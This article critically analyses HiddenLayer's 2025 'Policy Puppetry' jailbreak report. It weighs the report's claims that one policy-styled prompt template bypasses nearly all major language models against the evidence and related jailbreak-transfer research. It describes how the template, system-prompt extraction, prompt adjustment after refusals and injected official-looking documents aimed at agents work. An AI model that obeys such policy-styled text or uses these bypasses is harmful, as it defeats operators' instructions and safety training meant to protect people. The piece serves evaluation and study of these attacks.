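# The universality claim in HiddenLayer's Policy Puppetry report

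## Which models did HiddenLayer say it had bypassed?

Policy Puppetry is a technique for getting AI chatbots to produce content their developers trained them to refuse. It consists of a reusable prompt written to look like an official policy. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI systems, published it on 24 April 2025. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) reported that it worked on every large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind a chatbot) in their results table, which has 21 entries from eight providers.

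Conor McCauley, Kenneth Yeung, Jason Martin and Kasimir Schulz wrote the report. Schulz was HiddenLayer's director of security research and Martin its director of adversarial research, according to *Policy Puppetry* (Vema, 2025), an engineer's notes on a HiddenLayer webinar two weeks later. In Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025), McCauley said the team had a prompt that seemed very effective against ChatGPT 4o, tried it elsewhere, and was surprised to find that it worked on "practically all other models".

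### Safety training and the instruction hierarchy

A language model first learns to continue text, including harmful text. Its developer then trains it further, which includes safety training to teach it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) names a common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a prompt that gets a model to produce what safety training taught it to refuse.

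Operators, the companies that build products on a model, also give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. A bank might use one to keep its chatbot on the subject of banking. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models were easy to attack because they often gave the operator's system prompt no more weight than a stranger's message. At OpenAI, they trained a model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from web pages or other tools. They generated conversations in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. They trained it to follow both when the two agreed.

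In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method improved defence against system prompt theft by 63% and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, even though the team had deliberately kept jailbreaks out of the training data. In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, its first model with the method. The ranking has since gained a level. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) puts system instructions first, followed by those from the developer, the user and tools.

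Safety training and the instruction hierarchy are separate defences. As Wallace and colleagues pointed out, a jailbreak often contradicts no earlier instruction. When someone asks a bare model for a dangerous recipe, for example, there may be no operator instructions to override, only the model's safety training. HiddenLayer claimed to have bypassed both defences. In the report's opening summary, it called its technique the first "post-instruction hierarchy" bypass to be both universal (able to draw any kind of harmful content from a particular model) and transferable (able to draw a particular piece of harmful content from any model).

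HiddenLayer can at most have been first to get past the instruction hierarchy with one technique across many companies' models, because the hierarchy was already weak. Four days after OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, Willison (2024), in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, reported the security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that the new protection did little against common attacks. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, measured the problem two months before HiddenLayer's report. They gave six models harmless writing tasks with contradictory instructions, for example a system prompt demanding at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. Given one such instruction alone, the models followed it 75 to 91% of the time. When the two conflicted, the share of answers that satisfied only the higher-ranked one averaged 45.8% for GPT-4o mini,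 40.8% for GPT-4o, 29.9% for Claude and 9.6% for Qwen. Results still varied in August 2026, when *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reported on eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and in others an instruction's position made no difference.

The report's evidence on this point is also thinner than its summary suggests. McCauley and colleagues built one demonstration chatbot, with a system prompt telling it to decline requests for medical advice, and used a handcrafted policy-style prompt to get a treatment plan from it. They also showed system prompts apparently extracted from ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.7, but said the extraction did not work on the more advanced reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The results table follows a passage about harmful content and bears on that claim. It has no column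 for the hierarchy.

### The 21 entries

The table below groups HiddenLayer's entries by provider and adds the screenshots of harmful content that appear later in its report. In the model names, "B" stands for billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and "E" for the number of specialised sub-networks.

| Provider | Entries | Versions listed | Screenshots of harmful content |
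|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | ChatGPT 4o-mini, 4o, 4.5 Preview, 4.1, o1, o3-mini | 4o, o1, o3-mini |
| Meta | 5 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct Turbo, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct Turbo, Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct, Llama 4 Maverick 17B 128E Instruct FP8 | None |
| Google | 3 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro Preview | Gemini 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 |
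| DeepSeek | 2 | DeepSeek V3, R1 | R1 |
| Microsoft | 1 | Copilot | Copilot |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1 | Qwen2.5 72B | None |
| Mistral AI | 1 | Mixtral 8x22B | None |

HiddenLayer marked all 21 entries in its table "Yes" under "Effective", adding "with minor adjustments" for three of them (o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview).

Copilot is an odd entry in this list because it is a product, not a model. Microsoft built it largely on OpenAI's models, and HiddenLayer did not identify the one it reached, so the row may partly repeat an OpenAI row. But a product can also have filters around its model, so a prompt that worked on Copilot may have bypassed those as well as the model's safety training. The OpenAI rows are similarly ambiguous, because "ChatGPT" is the name of OpenAI's app and HiddenLayer did not specify whether it typed its prompts into the app or sent them straight to the models.

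The 21 entries are not independent trials. Five are Llama models from one company. OpenAI said GPT-4o mini had the same built-in safety measures as GPT-4o, plus an instruction hierarchy, so success on one makes success on the other less surprising. The spread across eight providers is more impressive, and it includes most of the companies a reader would have named in April 2025. The table omits xAI's Grok and OpenAI's o3, though both were available by then.

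### What stood behind each "Yes"

HiddenLayer's technique starts from a template, which is fixed prompt text with a slot for the particular request. Filling the slot produces the prompt sent to the model. Model output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can be refused on the first attempt and answered on the second. Researchers therefore normally report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful bypasses under a stated grading rule.

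McCauley and colleagues did not report an attack success rate or the number of attempts for any model, so a "Yes" might mean fifty successes in fifty attempts or one in fifty. They also did not say how they graded responses. A model can stop refusing and still produce something vague or wrong, so a tester who counts every answer that is not a refusal will find many more bypasses than one who requires specific, usable instructions. The report omits the model settings and does not list which kinds of harmful request were tried on which model.

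The report does include screenshots for some models. Seven entries have a captioned image of harmful content: ChatGPT 4o, o1 and o3-mini, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Copilot and DeepSeek R1. Two further images, for ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.7, show extracted system prompts. Another seven entries have no harmful-content image of their own but share a provider with a model that does. The last seven, all five Llama models plus Qwen and Mixtral, are supported only by the word in the table. A few recorded attempts would have been especially useful for these seven, because their developers let anyone download them and an outsider could test the same version years later.

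The screenshots also disproportionately show the difficult cases. Three of the seven are from entries marked as needing adjustments, and the other four are from the 18 entries with a plain "Yes".

One genuine screenshot is enough to show that a model can be bypassed, and HiddenLayer provided that evidence for seven entries, if the captions describe the images accurately. But HiddenLayer also called the technique "robust" and described it as a "point-and-shoot approach" that works against any underlying model. Those are claims about reliability, and a reader cannot judge them without attempt counts.

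### "All", "almost all" and "nearly all"

HiddenLayer described the scope of its claim inconsistently. The report's title includes "All Major LLMs", and in the summary HiddenLayer wrote "all major frontier AI models", meaning the most capable models of their day. In the body, McCauley and colleagues wrote that the template works "against all models" but that a single finished prompt works against "almost all models without any modifications". Three entries needed adjustments, which explains this "almost". Their conclusion is harder to reconcile with the title, because they wrote there that the bypass works against "almost all frontier AI models" and did not mention modifications.

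HiddenLayer's companion page for customers, which calls the technique "Prompt Puppetry", describes the bypassed models as "nearly all major frontier AI models". Its list of examples leaves out GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini but includes Gemini 2.5, so the omissions do not match the entries that needed adjustments. Vema recorded that by the May webinar, HiddenLayer was advertising a bypass of "more than 20" widely used models. That claim fits the table and is the most careful of the firm's claims.

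In these places, HiddenLayer never named a model that had withstood the technique. The "almost" may be left over from the point about modifications, or it may be ordinary caution about models the team never tried. The table can support a claim about every model it lists, but not about "all major models", because it leaves some major models out.

Press coverage put the broadest version of the claim in headlines and the qualifications further down. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* repeated "all major" in its opening sentence and mentioned minor adjustments later. "Almost all" appears only in a closing quotation from HiddenLayer. The full headline of CPO Magazine's *HiddenLayer Prompt Injection Attack Able to Break the Guardrails* ends "of All Major AI Models", but the article says one prompt worked across "nearly all of the target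 models". Forbes used "every" in its headline and "nearly every" in the text. Tangermann did the same in *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, for the news site Futurism. TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025) is the same article as the Forbes one.

These outlets' coverage made the claim well known but added no evidence for it, because none of them described a test of its own.

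### The firm's commercial interest

HiddenLayer sells a remedy for the problem it reported. McCauley and colleagues argued that models cannot reliably monitor themselves for dangerous content and therefore need additional security tools, "such as the HiddenLayer AI Security Platform", and they included an image of that platform detecting the attack. On the companion page, HiddenLayer wrote that developers would find the flaw extremely difficult to fix, since retraining a model against one trick tends to make it vulnerable to another, so outside monitoring like its own was critical. The page ends with an invitation to request a demonstration. In Forbes, the chief executive, Chris Sestito, urged companies and governments to adopt "dedicated AI security solutions", and HiddenLayer reposted the article in its newsroom.

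Arghire, in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reported a funding round in September 2026 that brought the total raised by HiddenLayer, founded in 2022, to more than $155 million. Microsoft's venture fund was among the investors, so Microsoft now has a stake in the firm that listed its product in the table. HiddenLayer (2026) announced at the same time that it had signed more than 50 new platform customers and that its annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold.

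A vendor in this position gains if a flaw looks widespread and impossible for model developers to repair, and HiddenLayer used its strongest language on those two points. In *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter called the report an "advertorial" for HiddenLayer's platform, and another compared the firm to a window-glass company hiring people to smash windows.

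HiddenLayer published the template, so anyone could test it, and other readers in the same thread ran the prompt and posted their results. This is good evidence against that suspicion, because inventing a result that others could check would have been risky for a security firm. But the report still lacks test details, so someone whose attempt fails cannot tell whether HiddenLayer overstated its result, used different settings or tried more often, or whether the provider has since blocked the prompt.

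## What did "universal" and "transferable" mean?

McCauley and colleagues called a bypass "universal" if it could get any kind of harmful content from one model, and "transferable" if it could get one particular piece of harmful content from any model. A bypass that works on only one model could therefore still be universal. Most people who see the title "Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs" will take "universal" to mean that the bypass works on every model, which is transferability by these definitions.

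The report does not keep to its own definitions. Near the end, it announces "a universal bypass for modern LLMs across models, organizations, and architectures", where "universal" again has its everyday meaning.

### A grid of requests and models

The difference between universality and transferability is easier to see on a grid with one row per harmful request and one column per model. A cell gets a tick if the template bypasses that model's safeguards when it contains that request. The template is universal for a model if every cell in that model's column has a tick, and transferable for a request if every cell in that request's row does.

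| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Request 2 | ✓ | | |
| Request 3 | ✓ | | |
| Request 4 | ✓ | | |

Here the bypass is universal for Model A and transferable for Request 1, so someone could truthfully call it "universal and transferable" even though half of the cells are empty.

HiddenLayer's grid would have 84 cells, because the report gives four example requests and its results table has 21 entries. One full column and one full row would cover only 24 cells. McCauley and colleagues claimed that their technique could produce "practically any form of harmful content from all major frontier AI models". That claim covers all 84 cells and nearly any row added later, since four requests are a small sample of "any form".

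Suppose each "Yes" in the results table stands for one success. That fills 21 cells, a quarter of the grid. If the team used the same request for every model, the successes complete a row and show that the template transfers for that request. If the team used different requests for different models, there may be no complete row. Either way, each model's column has only one success out of four, so the results would not show universality for even a single model. They would still be useful, because they would show that 21 systems had each produced something they were supposed to refuse.

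The team may have tried many more combinations than it published. Some rows may also have been harder to fill than others, since the team got more consistent results for some of the worst requests when it changed how it wrote them.

Whether a template fills the grid also depends on how many tries the tester allows. If each try in every cell has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of filling all 84 cells is a little over 1% with one try per cell and about 99% with three. Without attempt counts, even a full grid would not have shown how reliable the template was.

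### Where the two terms came from

An early paper on the subject, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), described short pieces of text that cause language systems to make errors, and called them "transferable across both examples and models". Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a separate word for each in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran an automated search for strings of text that would get a chatbot to comply when added to a harmful request. To be universal, a string had to work for any request a user might make, and to be transferable, it had to work on models that the search had not used.

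Zou and colleagues measured both properties as success rates. To test universality, they used 25 requests to build a string for each of two models, then tried each string on 100 new requests. The strings worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 84% for Llama 2. To test transfer, they used 388 requests and counted a success if any of four strings worked. The rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. On GPT-3.5, the best single short string worked for 47.4% of requests.

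The paper that made both terms familiar used "transferable" for strings that almost always failed on one of the major models of the time. Its results also contradict the statement in HiddenLayer's introduction that existing bypasses "are not universal". Two years earlier, the string for Vicuna had come close to being universal by HiddenLayer's own definition.

HiddenLayer's definition of "transferable" also drops the condition that a bypass must work on models its makers did not use to build it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) still includes this condition, defining transferability as the ability of a prompt optimised for one model to work on different, new ones. McCauley's account of taking a prompt from ChatGPT 4o to other models sounds like transfer in this sense. But the report does not identify the models the team used while developing the final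 template, and the team changed the prompt to suit the model for three entries. HiddenLayer's evidence therefore cannot meet Zou and colleagues' standard, which requires success rates on new requests and new models.

Some researchers use "universal" in its everyday sense. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the automated search and tried the resulting strings on 13 freely downloadable models. The strings often failed on models other than those used to build them, even when the two models were different sizes of Llama 2. But most strings built on the models with weaker safety training also worked on new requests from five different sets, so they were universal in Zou and colleagues' sense. The paper has since dropped "universal" from its title, which is now *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

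Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the clearer names "intra-model transfer" for success across requests on one model and "inter-model transfer" for success across models. They tested 100 requests on four open models and found that some requests succeeded with many strings and others with few. Some strings failed on the request the team had built them for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a string built for one would work on the other. A tester who sees a string succeed on one or two requests therefore cannot assume that it would work on other requests to the same model, even closely related ones.

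### A stricter test and a looser one

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, three months before HiddenLayer's report, used a stricter definition. It defined a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. The definition was based on what a non-expert would need to cause serious harm. A dangerous project has many steps, so one answer is of limited use, and a beginner cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

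Sharma and colleagues used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to test filters that screened both a model's prompts and its answers. They invited 405 people to get past the filters, offering up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unrestricted model's, nobody got more than six.

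This definition covers only one column and a block of related rows, so its subject is narrower than HiddenLayer's, but it sets a much higher standard for each cell. HiddenLayer's published evidence cannot meet that standard because the firm released no set of related questions with graded answers for any model. A tester cannot assume the answers are good. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbroken models answered test questions less accurately, although the most capable models lost little accuracy.

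A 2026 competition used a much looser standard. Participants attacked AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as an email or a web page. The aim was to make an agent do something harmful without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 models and 41 scenarios. It groups successful attacks with very similar wording and calls a group universal if it covers at least three scenarios.

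The largest group covered 21 scenarios and nine models, which make 189 combinations. It contained only 63 successful attacks, so at least two-thirds of the combinations had no recorded success. In their summary, Dziemian and colleagues wrote that universal strategies "transfer across 21 of 41 behaviors", using "transfer" for what HiddenLayer calls universality.

HiddenLayer's evidence could meet a standard like this, which allows small changes of wording and many empty cells. The report's seven images of harmful content would be enough if they show at least three different requests, but the captions name only the models. An attack that worked once may also fail when repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed on the same model as before.

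### Why a bypass can work on many models

McCauley and colleagues attributed their technique's reach to a "systemic weakness" in how many models learn from instructions and policy-related text. They described no experiment to test this explanation.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied why bypasses transfer at all. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, they argued that models trained on similar data learn to respond to inputs in similar ways, even if their internal workings differ. They illustrated this with a simple network whose output is f(x) = w·φ(x), where x is the input, φ(x) is the network's internal representation of it, and the weights w turn that representation into an output. A second network with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix, always gives the same output because the Qs cancel out.

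Any change to the input x therefore affects the two networks equally. But a change δ made directly to the internal representation adds w·δ to the first network's output and w·Qδ to the second's, and these amounts usually differ. A bypass written as text is a change to the input, so it may work on models whose internals look nothing alike.

Real models are similar but not identical, so the argument explains why an attack can transfer but doesn't guarantee that it will. Gupta and colleagues took 16 models that handle both text and images, built text attacks using two of them at a time, and tested the attacks on the other 14. The same attack could succeed every time on one model and never on another.

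In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied why some bypasses transfer between models and others don't. They ran 10,329 prompts on 20 open models, collected ten answers to each, and graded every answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A bypass was more likely to transfer if its average score on the first model was high and if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Some pairs of dissimilar models also shared bypasses.

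They then tested whether similarity was a cause. For three pairs of models, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. The two became more alike internally, and bypasses that were strong on the first model became more effective on the second. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had noticed that strings built on Vicuna worked especially well on OpenAI's models, and suspected this was because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

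Universality within one model may have a different cause. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) links it to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. In a sample of 350 strings, those that worked on the most requests also dominated the model's attention the most. The pattern held even among attempts the model refused, so it was not just a by-product of success.

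Most of this research concerns computer-generated strings, which are often nonsense to people. Angell and colleagues covered a wider range of bypasses, but none of these studies isolated the effect of making a prompt look like a policy. Even for the computer-generated strings, Ball and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a fine-grained understanding of when and why transfer occurs.

The general explanations make HiddenLayer's specific one harder to establish. If models trained on similar data share many weaknesses, a strong enough prompt of almost any style might work on models from eight providers. The technique's spread fits HiddenLayer's explanation, but it would also be expected if policy-related training data had nothing to do with it. A useful experiment would compare success rates with and without the policy styling, keeping the requests, models and everything else the same.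 McCauley and colleagues published no such comparison, and their template combined the policy styling with older techniques, so its success cannot show which part made it succeed. They also wrote that the prompt needs no particular format as long as the model can interpret it as policy. Without a separate way to measure that interpretation, a tester could explain any failure by saying that the model had not interpreted the prompt as policy.

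The nearest experimental support comes from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by the label that marks its source. Giving official-sounding text from a user more authority than it deserves would fit this finding, but the paper did not test policy-like text. In the agent competition, one of the universal groups consisted of formal documents that claimed to replace the agent's usual rules. It included 11 successful attacks across eight scenarios and five models, all from one participant. Official-looking text can evidently work on several companies' models, but the competition did not test whether training on policy documents is the reason.

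HiddenLayer's claim that the flaw is difficult to patch depends on the same untested explanation. A developer might have to change a large part of the training if the cause is how models learn from policy text in general, but a smaller fix might be enough if the template succeeds for a narrower reason.

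## How much did the prompt have to change from model to model?

McCauley and colleagues conflated three claims about how widely their method works. The first is that, for any model, someone can write a policy-style prompt that bypasses it. The second is that a single template works on every model, so an attacker only has to change the text in the request slot. The third and most ambitious is that a single finished prompt works on every model, word for word.

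| Claim | What may change between models | Table entries that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One technique works everywhere | Any of the wording, if the prompt still resembles a policy | 21 of 21 |
| One template works everywhere | Only the text in the request slot | 21 of 21 |
| One finished prompt works everywhere | Nothing | At most 18 of 21 |

The technique claim is that for every model, some policy-style prompt bypasses it, possibly a different one each time. The template claim is that a single template can produce a working prompt for every model. The finished-prompt claim is that one prompt works on every model. An attacker who has only the technique must find the right prompt for each target, while one who has the finished prompt can copy and paste it.

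In their opening summary, McCauley and colleagues wrote that a single finished prompt could be built for "all of the major frontier AI models". In the body of the report, they claimed this only for "almost all" models, though they still called it the "truly unique and groundbreaking feature" of their technique.

The table supports the weaker version. Eighteen of its 21 entries (86%) are a plain "Yes", and only o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview needed adjustments. All eight providers have at least one plain "Yes", including OpenAI with four and Google with two. The table also fits the introduction's more limited claim that one prompt per harmful request works against "popular models" from all eight.

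Eighteen is an upper limit because McCauley and colleagues never said they sent the same finished prompt to all 18 models. They wrote that writing the request differently gave more consistent results on "more advanced models", but did not name them. Three weeks after the report, an independent developer wrote in *Policy Puppetry Prompt Injection* (2025) that Claude 3.5, which the table lists as a plain "Yes", had also needed an adjusted prompt.

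### How minor were the adjustments?

Just before the table, McCauley and colleagues called the changes for the three exceptions "a few minor adjustments". Further down, they described their requests for advanced reasoning models as "quite a bit more complex". The changes were minor in that the team altered only the request slot of the template. HiddenLayer's report does not support TechSpective's claim of adjustments to "the prompt's structure", which would have meant a different template.

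The template claim holds because the changes stay inside the slot, though this is partly a technicality. If the slot can hold extra text as well as the request, two models can receive very different prompts from the same template. Under a stricter rule that allowed only the request in the slot, the template worked on at most 18 of the table's 21 entries, because the other three needed something extra.

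HiddenLayer published one adjusted request for Gemini 2.5, a different one for o1 and none for o3-mini. McCauley and colleagues did not say whether the o1 version also worked on Gemini 2.5 or on the 18 models that accepted the standard prompt. If it did, a single prompt would work on every model in the table, and the opening summary would be correct. They could have checked this by sending the o1 version to every model on their list.

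They also did not say how many refusals they met before they found versions that worked. In Vema's notes on the May 2025 webinar, Martin described an attacker using refusals as feedback and changing the prompt a little after each one. This is a different kind of attack from sending a fixed prompt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a method "dynamic" if it keeps querying a model and revises the prompt based on the answers. It leaves dynamic methods out of its tests, describing them as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

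*aiXamine* (2026), which compares models' safety and security, shows how much revising a prompt can matter. It scores models out of 100, and a higher score means more resistance. Its "Jailbroken" test uses direct jailbreaks, and PAIR is an automated method that keeps revising its prompt.

| Model | Score on Jailbroken | Score on PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.07 | 41.00 |
| GPT-4o | 84.21 | 5.00 |
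| DeepSeek R1 | 83.13 | 11.11 |

The two tests differ in other ways, so revision may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model can resist most ready-made prompts but fail against an attacker who keeps adjusting the prompt. A success after an unknown number of adjustments is therefore much weaker evidence that a prompt works across models than a success with a prompt fixed in advance.

### One technique, many finished prompts

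The technique claim is also the easiest of the three to satisfy, because one technique covers so many possible prompts. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources and including impersonation of authority and policy. They counted more than 100 million possible prompts, even after restricting how the blocks could combine. If an attacker can choose any prompt from a set that large, a technique can count as working on a model that refuses nearly all of them.

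The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had assembled. They counted a combination as successful if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations succeeded, compared with 77% of the experts'. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were about 2% and 46%. The experts had not tailored their set to any particular model, so most of the difference came from careful composition. None of the 1,500 combinations succeeded on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show how much success can depend on which finished prompt a tester uses, although the experiment did not test HiddenLayer's template.

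Timm and colleagues also adapted published prompts instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have blocked the exact versions in wide circulation. "What transfers is the underlying mechanism", they wrote. They gave this as a reason for their design and did not measure it. At the webinar, HiddenLayer's speakers made a similar distinction between the technique and the finished prompt. According to Vema, they said that existing detectors were effective against the examples in the report and that providers could potentially block specific attacks, but that the technique could survive extensive rewording.

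HiddenLayer also said that several prominent parts of the published template were optional. If a tester copies the template and the model refuses, the refusal is therefore evidence against the template and the finished prompt, but hardly any evidence against the technique.

### Do reasoning models resist better?

McCauley and colleagues explained the three exceptions by writing that more advanced reasoning models "appear better aligned and slightly more resilient". The table gives this some support, because all three exceptions are among the four entries that are clearly reasoning models (o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and DeepSeek R1). If the exceptions were distributed at random among the table's 21 entries, the chance of this would be 4 in 1,330, or about 0.3%. The true odds are less striking, since o1 and o3-mini come from the same developer and probably share much of their safety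 training, but the pattern still does not look like chance.

R1 is the awkward case because HiddenLayer listed it as a plain "Yes", even though it was among the best-known reasoning models of early 2025 and the word "advanced" does not obviously exclude it.

A more likely explanation is that the developers of the three exceptions had put more work into safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model published the same month as HiddenLayer's report, found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. It called this unsurprising, since R1 "has not undergone extensive safety training", and reported some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek V3. If this explanation is right, R1 needed no adjusted prompt because it had less safety training, and its ability to reason did not make up for that.

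Other comparisons also suggest that reasoning alone adds little protection. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) tested reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts with 35 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded on average 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. R1 did slightly better than its non-reasoning counterpart (34.9% against 39.1%), which seems to conflict with the *Thoughtology* finding, although the two studies used different tests. In the Qwen family there was practically no difference. In *aiXamine*'s overall jailbreak scores, R1 (51.8) was about level with GPT-4o (51.4) and well behind Claude 3.5 (70.5), neither of which is a reasoning model.

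In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team had jailbroken every model it tested, likewise attributed progress in general to "effort and investment, as opposed to just models getting smarter".

Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits neither explanation well. It can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, and McCauley and colleagues did not say which setting they used. *SoK* (2026), a survey that ran several attack methods against ten models, found that Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1-mini were the hardest to bypass, each with an average attack success rate of about 17%. If strong resistance alone explained the adjustments, Claude 3.7 should have needed one, yet HiddenLayer gave it a plain "Yes". Policy-style prompts may have suited Claude unusually well, or the standard prompt may have worked on it only after many tries, which the table would not show.

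OpenAI's reasoning models, at least, probably did resist the prompt. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that the published template, used without changes, mostly failed on the company's later gpt-oss models.

### From ChatGPT 4o to the other models

McCauley's account of the discovery, which TechSpective also carried, is the best argument for the claim that one finished prompt worked across models. McCauley said the team was surprised that a prompt that did well on ChatGPT 4o also got past practically all the other models. A prompt written for one model that worked unchanged on 17 others would be a remarkable case of transfer.

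According to Vema's second-hand notes, HiddenLayer's speakers said they originally developed the technique to attack AI agents, such as a tax adviser built on one of the firm's internal models. They also said they added one element of the published template to make it work on more models. If so, an earlier version worked on fewer, and the team improved it by checking it against several. The published prompt would then be partly fitted to the models in the table, and a count of 18 would overstate how well it should work on a model the team had never tried. McCauley's surprise may have been about the earlier version, whose results HiddenLayer did not publish.

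### A "point-and-shoot approach"

Near the end of the report, McCauley and colleagues wrote that attackers no longer have to adjust their attacks for each model. They called the technique a "point-and-shoot approach" and said that an attacker need not know which model is the target, because it would succeed on "any underlying model". Five days later, Kristin Sestito (2025) repeated the claim about "any underlying model" in *Universal Bypass Discovery*, HiddenLayer's companion page for customers, although the page opens with "nearly all".

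The three exceptions contradict this directly, because the team did adjust its prompt for them. Other parts of the report are no easier to square with it:

- The variant that extracts system prompts, besides not applying to advanced reasoning models, requires the attacker to fill in the name of the target model, so nobody can use it blind.
- Attacks on a particular application were, in the report's words, "extremely effective when handcrafted to circumvent a specific system prompt". Someone who handcrafts an attack has to know or guess what the operator told the model.
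- The team cut its prompt to about 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and wrote that this kept "a relatively high degree of transferability". For a longer shortened version they claimed "similar levels" of effectiveness and transferability to the original. They gave no figures for either, so the loss could be one model or ten.

An attendee at the webinar said that, in small tests, GPT-4o could resist an attack that did not target specific parts of its system prompt. According to Vema's record, Martin replied that an attacker can learn from refusals what to change, and that the team generally had no trouble getting past GPT-4o or Claude 3.7. That may well be true, but the reply describes a patient attacker who adapts the attack to the target.

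"Point-and-shoot" is nearly right in a weaker sense. A person using an unfamiliar chatbot could send the standard prompt and, if the model refused, try an adjusted one. This takes no knowledge of the model, and for someone seeking harmful content, sending three prompts is little more work than sending one.

The finished-prompt claim matters most for indirect prompt injection, the kind of hidden attack on AI agents that the 2026 competition tested. The attacker may not know which model will read the text, may never see a refusal and may get no second try. Vema's notes include the argument that a transferable attack allows broad campaigns instead of targeted ones. The accompanying demonstration was a recorded attack on a Claude agent, a target the team had chosen and knew. HiddenLayer's table has no entries for indirect prompt injection.

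HiddenLayer has since made a broader claim, writing in a podcast summary on its news page that a jailbreak it published "two years ago still works on every major model". It did not name the jailbreak or mention any adjustments. It may have meant Policy Puppetry, although that will not be two years old until April 2027. If so, the claim is easier to believe of the technique than of the published prompt, which every provider could have blocked since it appeared.

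## Did outside testers get the same results?

Outsiders began trying HiddenLayer's template soon after it came out, but most posted anecdotes. Only one group appears to have published success rates, and it tested models not on HiddenLayer's list.

### Informal tests on Hacker News

The earliest results came from readers of the Hacker News thread *The Policy Puppetry Prompt* in April 2025. One user tried the prompt on hosted versions of DeepSeek R1 and V3 and on several local models. It failed on all of them, and the user concluded that HiddenLayer was lying or that the flaw was "already patched". Another tried several variants on Claude and never got its system prompt. A third said the prompt failed on Copilot. But a fourth user, using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, got DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce what looked like their system prompts.

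These reports are weak evidence in either direction. None of the users said how many times they tried the prompt or how often it worked. The two Claude users may also have tested different setups. Anthropic's app has a system prompt and other safeguards, while a model reached through a service like OpenRouter typically has only the instructions the caller supplies. Copilot ended the conversation and told the user to start a new one, which looks more like a filter in the product than a refusal by the model.

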